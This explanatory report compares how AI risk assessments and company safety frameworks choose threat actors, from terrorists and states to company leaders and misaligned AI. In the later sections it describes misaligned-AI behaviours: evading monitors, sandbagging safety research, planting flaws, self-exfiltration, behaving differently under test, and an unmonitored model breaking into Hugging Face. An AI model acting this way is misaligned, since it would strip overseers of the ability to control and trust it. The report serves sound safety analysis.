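# Which threat actors AI risk assessments leave out, and why

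## Threat actors and how assessments select them

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and what would reduce it. AI companies assess their own models, and governments assess the dangers their countries face. All of these assessments rest on an assumption about who would cause the harm. Instructions for growing a pathogen are more dangerous in a terrorist cell than in a vaccine laboratory, and software that searches millions of messages for signs of dissent is dangerous mainly when a government uses it. No assessor can study every possible culprit, so each picks some and leaves out the rest. That choice determines which tests the assessor runs and which safeguards follow.

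Many AI companies set out their choices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. The research organisation METR counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

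### Threats, accidents and threat models

A threat actor is a person, group, organisation, state or AI system that could cause harm through its own actions. Official definitions are similar. The US standards agency NIST's glossary defines a *threat actor* as "an individual or a group posing a threat" and, more loosely, as an instigator of risk with the capability to do harm, which would fit a machine as well as a person. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) prefers the word "adversary" in its *Risk Lexicon* and includes governments in the definition.

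According to DHS, a threat differs from an accident because it has a target. A chemical tank that somebody forgot to shield is an accidental hazard, the product of negligence, error or unintended failure, whereas a plot to blow up the tank is a threat. The distinction matters when quantifying risk because attackers react to defences. An attacker who meets a new barrier may wait, pick another target, bring more resources or change the method, which DHS calls threat shifting. Because floods don't adapt in this way, past frequencies are a fair guide to floods but a poor one to attacks, especially attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

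A threat model describes who could cause a given harm, by what steps and with what resources. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how developers build threat models. Analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work back to what an AI model could contribute, or start from the model's abilities and work forward to the harm. They then specify the attacker's tasks and the other tools the attacker would need.

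A threat model's name usually describes what might happen. METR found that the most common threat models in company policies were biological weapons assistance, cyberattack and automated AI research. Readers have to check the definition of each threshold to find out who is assumed to carry out the threat.

### Six classes of actor

*Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the think tank Federation of American Scientists, lists a broad range of threat actors: states, militaries, intelligence agencies, AI developers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations. Six classes are enough for comparing assessments.

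Foreign states include their intelligence services and the contractors and proxies who work for them. Terrorists and criminals share a class because both usually start outside the developer with modest means. They differ in that criminals want money and will repeat whatever pays, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once. Insiders are people with authorised access to a developer's systems, from contractors to the chief executive. The developer's leaders are also insiders, but they need a separate class because they oversee the company's insider-threat programme and can change it or switch it off.

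The home government is the government of the country where the assessor is based, and it is often the assessor's regulator or customer. The term comes from the Seoul commitments, which define it by the location of a company's headquarters and treat home governments as "trusted actors". The sixteen original signatories were headquartered in the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, so each of those six governments was a trusted actor to some signatories and a foreign state to the others.

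The remaining candidate is a misaligned AI, a system that acts on aims its developers and users did not intend. People disagree about whether it belongs on the list. The Federation of American Scientists describes one camp that sees AI as a normal technology, so that the source of the threat is still a human with a better tool. Another camp expects capable systems with quite different goals to settle on similar intermediate steps, because those steps help with almost any goal, and some of them would be harmful. By the definitions above, a misaligned AI starts as an accident, since nobody meant to build it that way. But a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it is reacting to defences, as a human adversary would. That is enough reason to count it as an actor, even for those who think the danger is remote.

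Commercial incentives feature in many accounts of AI risk, but they belong to none of these classes, and listing them as a seventh actor would count the same harms twice. The Federation treats threat as intent multiplied by capability, and a market has neither. Commercial incentives influence what the actors do. Leaders who fear a rival may release a model before testing it properly. A government that relies on its AI industry for growth may be lenient with it, and a foreign state may steal what its own firms cannot yet build. An employee may sell a secret because a competitor pays well, and most criminals are already motivated by money. Haste also leaves developers less time to notice that a model has picked up unintended aims. Commercial pressure can also do damage without a hostile actor, through skipped tests and thin staffing, and that damage is an accident in the DHS sense.

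### Using, stealing and controlling a model

Actors of the same class can gain access to a model in different ways. The most familiar is through the product, where the actor opens an account and types requests. The developer has most of the control in this case, because it can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

An actor who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without restrictions or monitoring. RAND, the US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that training a leading model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, while running a stolen one requires only the hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments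 that language models process.

The remaining route is legal authority over the model, which requires no theft. A chief executive can order staff to run a version of the model that refuses nothing, and a government may be able to demand access by law. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, counts insiders as acting without authorisation when they pass secrets to somebody with no right to them. An executive who misuses the company's own model passes nothing to anybody, so even good security against theft does not address this case. Checks on the people in charge might help, such as divided authority over the most capable systems or records that leaders cannot erase.

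The same actor can take more than one route. A foreign intelligence service might subscribe under a false name this year and steal the weights next year. A misaligned AI is harder to classify because it already runs on the developer's machines. It could abuse the permissions it has, which resembles control by right, or copy its own weights to an outside server, which amounts to theft.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

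The field has a common scale for theft, RAND's five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5), which sort attacks by the resources behind them. RAND developed the classes after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Nuclear regulators use a comparable tool called a design basis threat, which officially describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat.

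| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and access | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
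| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

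Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. A developer at a given level can likely stop attacks by the matching class, so one at SL3 can likely stop an OC3 attack. RAND's wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. The experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5.

The scale measures actors' strength and includes little about who they are, which makes some of them hard to place. RAND put insiders beside crime syndicates because stopping either takes a comparable investment, though it concedes that the necessary measures only partly overlap. It lists a senior researcher as an example of an insider but gives the company's leadership no row of its own. A home government's resources would place it in OC4 or OC5, but RAND's analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign nation working in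 secret. RAND warns that weights would be much harder to protect for developers whose own country's intelligence services operate at home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat AI as a channel for leaks. A coding assistant might show restricted material to the wrong employee, or a human adversary might poison a model's training data so that the model reveals secrets when triggered.

### Weak actors and powerful actors

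"Misuse" covers two different dangers. One is that AI gives weak actors abilities they never had. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a serious effort to produce biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, and the fear is that a similar group could succeed with expert guidance from AI. How bad this would be depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because the people trying to stop such a group will have the same guidance. The other danger is that AI gives actors who are already powerful far more power over everyone else. A government might use AI to watch its population more closely than any secret police could, or the head of an AI company might use the company's best systems to seize power.

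Company frameworks tend to focus on less-resourced actors. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers concentrate on cases where AI would let these actors do what only a few well-resourced ones could do before. This makes sense for weapons, because a state that already makes nerve agents gains little from a chatbot's advice on chemistry. The reasoning applies less well to seizing power, where the actor may not lack knowledge. For example, a ruler who wants to watch everybody is short of loyal staff, and AI can do the work those staff would do.

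The two dangers also call for different remedies. Training a model to refuse, or removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, works against outsiders who use the model through the product. It does much less against people who can order a different version. It still helps somewhat, because a leader whose standard model refuses to help with a coup must first obtain one that will, and a company can make that hard to do unnoticed. But much of what an oppressive government would want is ordinary work, such as transcribing calls or matching faces, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse.

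### A formula for added risk

A simple sum shows what follows from leaving an actor out. For each class of actor *i*, let N be the number of actors, A the attempts each makes per year, Δp the rise in the chance of success that is due to AI, and L the loss if an attempt succeeds. Then:

Added risk per year = Σᵢ Nᵢ × Aᵢ × Δpᵢ × Lᵢ

This is a version of the formula common in national security work, in which risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. DHS similarly splits the likelihood of a successful attack into the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt works. One of its examples has a 5% chance of an attack, a 10% chance that the guards fail to stop it and a 30% chance that the security equipment then fails, which makes the overall chance 0.15%. If AI doubled the chance of equipment failure to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 0.3%. The added risk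 is that increase of 0.15 percentage points multiplied by the loss a successful attack would cause.

The number of attempts can matter as much as each attempt's chance of success. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a state aimed 100 of them at one developer, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 87%.

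In an example with invented numbers, fifty terrorist groups each make one attempt every fifty years, AI raises the chance of success by one percentage point, and each success kills 100,000 people. AI then adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Five company leaderships each make one attempt to seize power every thousand years, AI raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, and each success kills two million people. This also adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, so an assessor who considers only the terrorists reports half the combined risk. Leaving out a class of actors sets its contribution to zero, which is the same as asserting that such actors do not exist, never try, gain nothing from AI or do no harm when they succeed. Few assessors would make any of those claims about foreign states, for example.

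Nobody has good figures for how often company leaders attempt a coup. Leaving the threat out of an assessment in effect sets its likelihood at zero, though an assessor might fairly say that a made-up number is worse than none. DHS describes break-even analysis, which avoids the problem by calculating how likely a threat would have to be before a given measure paid for itself. Readers can then judge whether the real likelihood is above or below that threshold.

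The formula has limits. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that threat, vulnerability and consequence are not independent, since attackers adapt and a defence against one may invite another. It also argues that the most significant threats arise from interaction between actors. A sum over separate classes handles those threats poorly, because a foreign state that bribes an insider could be counted in two terms or in neither. A term can also be negative, where AI helps defenders more than attackers. The sum is best used as a checklist of what an assessor has to judge.

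### Stated exclusions, silent omissions and actors without a safeguard

Assessments leave actors out in three ways. One is a stated exclusion, where a document names an actor as outside its scope. RAND's remark about developers and their own intelligence services comes close to this. The exclusion still leaves a gap, but readers can see it and challenge it, and someone else can do the missing work.

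A silent omission occurs when a document does not mention an actor as a possible source of harm. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, home governments are to advise companies on their risk thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish, but the commitments never mention these governments as a danger. Such omissions are hard to interpret because the text would read the same whether the drafters judged the possibility negligible, thought it undiplomatic to raise, or never considered it.

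The third way to leave out an actor is to mention it without tying it to any test, threshold or protective measure. A framework might list rogue executives among its concerns and then test only whether a novice can get help with a weapon. The Seoul commitments do better on insiders, because companies promise to invest in safeguards against them, but only to protect model weights, which covers only theft. This kind of omission is the easiest of the three to miss, because anyone who searches the document for the actor's name will find it.

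## Adversaries named in company safety frameworks

Most company frameworks describe the attacker in a phrase or two, and some do not describe one at all. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected every passage that characterises a threat actor from twelve developers' policies, as in force on April 21, 2026. The search covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

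METR had already compared policies from the same twelve developers, using older versions of some. Its list of common elements starts with capability thresholds, the security of model weights and safeguards on released models. These concern models and protections, while Zhang asked whom the protections should stop. The table summarizes the answers.

| Developer | Edition | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack |
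|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | Somebody who is not a subject-matter expert | A moderately skilled actor, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced teams with expert backing | None |
| G42 | February 2025 | A person with introductory biology; "a determined actor" | "A determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
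| Magic | July 2024 | A malicious non-expert or expert | A malicious expert; a talented undergraduate with time and money |
| Meta | April 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of high skill | A task that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Medium-skilled people; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled actors up to well-resourced experts |
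| OpenAI | April 2025 | Novices, experts, terrorists | Unilateral actors, professional hackers |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | 2024 to 2025 | None | None |

Four of the twelve frameworks describe no actor in either area, and two others give less detail about actors than they appear to. Meta's cyber wording describes how difficult the task is but not who would want it done. Some of G42's wording lists techniques, such as prompt engineering and fine-tuning, that many kinds of people could use.

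A company may act on a danger that its framework omits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattack, yet Zhang notes that the company withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns. Still, outsiders can only hold a company to commitments it has written down.

When a policy does describe an adversary, the description is often too vague to test against. Zhang asks what makes an actor an expert, how much money counts as "well-resourced" and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. Many policies don't specify. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, comes closest with its description of an undergraduate who has three months and $1 million worth of computing.

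This vagueness matters in testing because evaluators must decide how many attempts a model gets at each task, and the right number depends on the attacker's time and money. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* allows ten attempts and puts a model in the lowest risk band if its chance of solving simple hacking challenges within that limit is below 75% in every category. Ten attempts may be plenty for a bored teenager but far too few for a criminal group that can leave a model running all week. Meta promises its test agents a generous computing budget, but it does not tie the ten-attempt limit to any particular attacker.

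Two companies can also appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. Zhang notes that each is then measuring the change from a different baseline, and compares this with environmental, social and governance ratings of companies. Six rating agencies assessed different attributes, and their ratings had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71 with one another.

Zhang's other main finding is that major developers that publish their weights for anyone to download, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published no descriptions of threat actors. These developers arguably need such descriptions most, because they cannot recall downloaded weights, watch how people use them or close an abuser's account. Publishing weights also makes theft unnecessary, since an attacker who would otherwise need a crime syndicate's resources to break in can download the same file for free.

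### Why frameworks start with novices

All eight policies that describe an actor for CBRN weapons include a non-expert. There are good reasons to start with non-experts. Zhang argues that an attacker's existing knowledge determines how much help AI has to provide, so a beginner depends on the model for things a specialist can already do. In the formula for added risk, novices plausibly have both a high Δp and a high N, since far more people have a basic science education than have ever worked with dangerous pathogens. Terrorists also tend to spend little. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars.

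Typical plots are a poor guide to the worst ones, though. By Zhang's figures, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. An assessor who considered only lone amateurs would miss both groups. Most of the frameworks avoid this mistake on paper. Anthropic, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also describe experts or well-funded teams, while the CBRN descriptions from Amazon and Google DeepMind include only actors with less skill and funding.

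States are the more obvious omission. Of Zhang's extracts, only Google DeepMind's cyber entry names a state as the attacker. Leaving states out is easier to defend for known weapons than for new ones, because even a government may lack the right specialists for a new weapon.

Anthropic's wording for this case has changed repeatedly. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026 its example was an expert-backed team with moderate resources. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, describes a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. That team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists.

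The new wording is probably better for designing a test, because it specifies money and skill and leaves the attacker's nationality open. But it no longer reflects a state's ability to shield its weapon makers from the police and give them years to work, advantages that a private group with the same budget can't count on.

### Six attributes for describing an attacker

Zhang proposes replacing labels like "moderately skilled" with a profile that rates an attacker on six attributes. RAND's attacker classes combine people, time, money and access into a single grade. Zhang rates factors like these separately, so a profile can show that an attacker is strong in one and weak in another. Five attributes have five tiers and one has four, which makes 12,500 possible profiles.

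The table's last column shows one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised graduate researcher. This person has graduate training in microbiology, works alone, can use a shared university laboratory and has pursued the plan for several months with very little money.

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using and altering AI models | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs that redefine what is possible | Tier 2: runs a model on infrastructure the actor controls |
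| Prior domain knowledge | Relevant expertise without AI's help | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery | Tier 3: some specific expertise, can plan an approach |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the human network | One person or a tiny cluster doing everything | An institution of 100 or more people | Tier 1: works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already within reach | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | Tier 2: restricted or institutional access |
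| Financial capacity | Money to buy what is missing | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Tier 1: under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Duration of the effort, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Tier 4: one to six months |

Because the researcher in this profile already understands microbiology, a quiz on laboratory knowledge would show little about how much the model helps. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help somebody plan a long project and get past practical obstacles. The participants in such a test should have doctorates or similar training, rather than being second-year undergraduates, who would suit a study of novices.

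Zhang's second example is a group of five criminals with rented infrastructure and moderate funds, who want to be paid within a week. They can use AI tools well but know little about their targets. The useful test for them is whether the model speeds up research on a victim over several sessions. An assessor could call both the researcher and the gang "moderately capable" and then run the wrong test for at least one of them.

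Some of the tiers have solid evidence behind them. The organisational tiers draw on a study of 254 cases in the Global Terrorism Database, and the time tiers use planning times from 272 American terrorism cases. The evidence for the top financial tier is sparse, and Zhang calls that tier preliminary. Assigning tiers also takes judgement, and two assessors could easily disagree about the same person. For example, Zhang describes the graduate researcher as having little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits the first tier of technical sophistication better than the second, the tier given in the profile.

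A larger limitation for identifying omitted actors is that the profile deliberately ignores identity and affiliation. The chief executive of a leading AI company would score near the top on almost every row, as would the head of a major foreign intelligence service, although the chief executive already controls the model and the intelligence chief would have to steal it. None of the six attributes covers legal authority over the model. A misaligned AI also barely fits the scheme, since organisational capacity refers to a network of humans. The attributes describe outsiders well once an assessor has decided to consider them.

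### Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI by class of actor

Zhang's extracts cover only CBRN weapons and cyberattack, so they cannot show whether a policy leaves out insiders, company leaders, governments or the AI itself. The next table compares what the developers' own texts say about all six classes of actor, using version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of Meta's framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). "Covered" means that the company ties the actor to a test, threshold or protective measure, regardless of how good that measure is.

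| Class | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and criminals | Covered for chemical and biological weapons; no cyberattack threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Foreign states | Covered mainly in recommendations to the industry | Covered, as unspecified "state actors" | No entry among the tracked risks; general security against external adversaries |
| Insiders | Covered by planned monitoring; a stated exclusion in the 2025 security standard | Covered for theft of and tampering with weights | Covered, as internal adversaries |
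| Company leaders | Covered only in a recommendation to the industry | Silent omission | No entry among the tracked risks; the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions |
| Home government | Silent omission | Silent omission | No entry among the tracked risks; consulted as an adviser |
| Misaligned AI | Covered | Covered | Covered |

OpenAI's column needs a caveat about dates because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In May, OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal duties. In that announcement, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The old Preparedness Framework was still in use on September 1, when the company announced in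 *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity.

All three developers discuss misaligned AI, the most speculative of the six actors, in more detail than they discuss their own leaders or governments. Anthropic calls for a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

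Meta added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, focusing on losing the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it afterwards. Its tests start with simple checks, such as whether a model can complete a hidden side task without spoiling its main one. Models that pass go on to harder tests, such as whether they can identify and evade a monitoring system. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its High level for cybersecurity.

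A safety framework can name an adversary and still offer weak protection against it. One of Meta's illustrative criteria lets a model score as high as 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. During a test at OpenAI, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's framework tied its misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so they may not have applied to a model still in testing. The company has since required monitoring when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, which takes about 20% more computing.

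Some entries in these documents name a harm but not who would cause it. OpenAI lists influence operations and election interference under "harmful manipulation". A foreign intelligence service, a political party, a governing party or the company itself could run such a campaign, and each would call for a different safeguard. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring would help against outside customers, but much less if the company's leaders or their government were behind the campaign.

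### Insiders and stolen weights

Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders is the clearest stated in these documents. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The previous edition had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The standard is part of a package of safeguards that Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve.

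Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The biological and chemical threat it considered required many people to gain access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's refusals across many topics, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. The automated-research threat in the same edition mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

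Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about outsiders. In a passage that Zhang quotes, it says the actors who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to match the ability of RAND's OC3 groups to steal weights.

Both arguments are sensible if the thief is also the eventual user, but weaker if the thief passes the model on. A single employee who posted the weights online would give a model without safeguards to everyone who had been relying on a jailbreak, and a criminal syndicate could sell a stolen copy to people who could never have stolen it themselves. A company might reply that this chain of events is less likely than a jailbreak, and for models with modest abilities that is probably right. But the reply depends on a judgement about how thieves behave, which a company could check against the history of leaked hacking tools and stolen data.

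Anthropic named the groups it excluded, gave its reasons and recorded the change, so critics can dispute the specifics. Meta promises baseline controls against "internal and external threat actors" but doesn't specify how capable an insider those controls could stop, so its promise is harder to check than Anthropic's, though it sounds broader.

### Company leaders and home governments

Anthropic is the only one of the three to name an AI company's chief executive as a possible threat. It says that a developer whose models could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls or monitoring that stop people from getting around it. The controls should bind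 employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO" and take account of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product.

This text is in the column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following that column. Its own plan, in the column beside it, is different:

| | Recommendation to the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
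|---|---|---|
| People addressed | Employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff | "Insiders", both humans and AI systems |
| Main measure | Compartments, controls or monitoring that restrict what insiders can do | Central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for concerning behaviour |
| Stated aim | A strong argument that insiders could not cause a catastrophe | An "eyes on everything" view of internal development |
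| Status | No unconditional promise to comply | A plan the company expects to carry out whatever others do |

A chief executive is an insider, so the logging plan could in principle catch one. The plan would also include checks for training that departs from the public constitution, the document that defines how Anthropic's models should behave. These checks are useful because a leader who wanted a secretly loyal model would probably have to alter its training. But logs restrain a chief executive only if people outside the chief executive's control read them and can act on them.

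Anthropic divides some of that power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on each risk report. They must then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, and the trust can demand an external review. These arrangements would make it harder to get away with a dishonest risk report, but they would do less to stop a chief executive from privately ordering an unrestricted model, which is the danger the recommendation describes.

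The recommendation could also become binding in two cases. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company promises to require a strong safety argument similar to what it recommends for the industry. It would delay development if necessary, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. It also promises to require a strong safety argument if all competitors with such models can make their own. Either argument would presumably include controls on the chief executive. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a less careful rival.

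Anthropic's reason for this arrangement is that one developer cannot make the whole industry safe. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the industry moves. This is a strong argument about expensive measures, such as security that could stop a major state, but it applies less obviously to controls on a company's own chief executive, since a board can divide up access to the company's most capable models whatever its rivals do. The best reply is that strictly dividing access slows down research, so even internal controls reduce a company's lead. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of how much.

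OpenAI and Meta treat their leaders mainly as the people who make the decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes all final decisions on releasing models and accepting the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision, which is a real check on a reckless release if the board hears about it in time. OpenAI also says that its approach to the most dangerous models must withstand malicious insiders, but it does not specify how senior they might be.

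Each company's complaints channel also suggests whom it expects to misbehave. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must reach a member of the board. It makes no equivalent promise for reports about the chief executive, although the board receives quarterly updates on all reports. At Meta, every report goes to an internal governance team and two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the director in charge of alignment and risk. Those executives also decide whether to release a model. A complaint about either executive would therefore reach that executive, though Meta allows anonymous reports and promises protection from retaliation.

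These documents mostly describe home governments as advisers and regulators. OpenAI would consult the US government about safeguards against nuclear threats, and Meta says that assessing some catastrophic risks will require help from government officials. Meta doesn't distinguish between home and foreign governments, so its term "state actors" could include the United States.

Anthropic comes closest to raising the issue in its security recommendations. It recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime", and adds that those who are bound by one need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. Excluding actors on condition of good behaviour makes sense for rival companies that submit to the same inspections, but Anthropic does not explain whether the exclusion would also cover the government that runs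 them. That government could have the legal power to demand the weights, with no higher authority to make it follow the rules.

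## Exclusions in company risk reports

A risk report applies a company's framework to the models the company has, but some actors covered by the framework do not appear in the report. Anthropic's policy, for example, recommends controls that would bind an AI company's chief executive, but none of the four threat models in its risk reports is about a chief executive.

Anthropic's reports are the most detailed of their kind. They assess the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff can use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report on one model at a time, in documents that accompany a release and compare test results with the thresholds in the company's framework. These documents use the same list of actors as the framework. OpenAI's framework has no entry for company leaders or the home government among its tracked risks, so a system card (the safety document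 for a new model) that follows it has no natural place to discuss them. Company leaders are also hard to cover in a document about a single model because the harm they could do depends less on the model's scores than on who inside the company may run it without restrictions.

The closest thing to a shared assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered one threat actor, the AI itself. METR studied the AI agents that work inside these companies and the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which an AI system runs outside its developer's control.

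### The actors in Anthropic's four threat models

In February, Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) under the current version of its policy. The next edition, published on August 14, covers the period up to July 15. It keeps the same four threat models and discusses the two about weapons in one chapter. The August ratings below follow a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

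| Threat model | Assumed actor | Risk in February | Risk in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later renamed misalignment in high-stakes settings | An AI model with powerful access inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Whoever controls the research, or an AI with dangerous goals | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Very low but not negligible | Low |
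| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Moderately resourced actors, such as expert-backed teams | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Private weapon-makers are the only people described specifically, and no threat model is devoted to foreign states. A state weapons programme would presumably count as a well-resourced actor, and in February Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help such actors make novel weapons.

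The rating for known weapons changed partly because Anthropic had been wrong about access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats went unfiltered for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the lapse affected roughly 50,000 people who rated or wrote material for the company's outside vendors, and only the vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it still retroactively changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". The February threat model covered the right kind of actor, a person with few resources, but most of its safeguards depended on that person being an outside customer who had to get past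 the filters.

Hackers are missing from the table because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet the blogger argues that offensive hacking ability influenced the August report more than anything else. It contributed to the higher misalignment rating, the decision to keep Mythos 5 from general release, and a plan to retain customers' data for 30 days on the most capable models. Anthropic had seen attackers take over a customer's account and use it against them, and had caught several of these attackers only by comparing many requests over time. The company has safeguards against hackers but publishes no overall judgement of how much catastrophic risk they pose.

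Anthropic explained in February that its risk reports cover a small number of especially salient catastrophic risks, while its usage policy and other research deal with the rest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission of cyberattacks odd but accepts that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

The threat model for automated research is the only one that could cover people who want power rather than weapons. In February Anthropic warned that very fast research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between nations. The August edition, as quoted by thezvi, gives the example of an authoritarian regime that builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI and uses it to wage war or monitor its citizens. An AI company's leaders or a democratic government could in principle build the same lead. February's warning about power within nations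 could cover both, but the August example directs readers' attention to foreign governments.

The February safeguards for this threat were checks on the models' research abilities and on whether the models had dangerous goals. Neither check would reveal a person with such goals. By August, Anthropic also listed its planned logs of internal development, which might reveal such a person, and research into security against the strongest attackers. Better security would help if a regime tried to get ahead through theft, but not if it built its own models.

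### The AI system as an actor

Anthropic's work on AI as a threat actor is newer than its work on human misuse. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly for serious misuse by people. The sabotage reports that followed cover a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that would greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half.

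The February edition describes eight pathways to this outcome, six of them inside the developer. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or undermine a particular project. It could leave flaws in code, or in training data, that help later models misbehave. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running within the company without permission. In the other two pathways, a model could undermine research at another large AI developer or distort decisions inside a major government.

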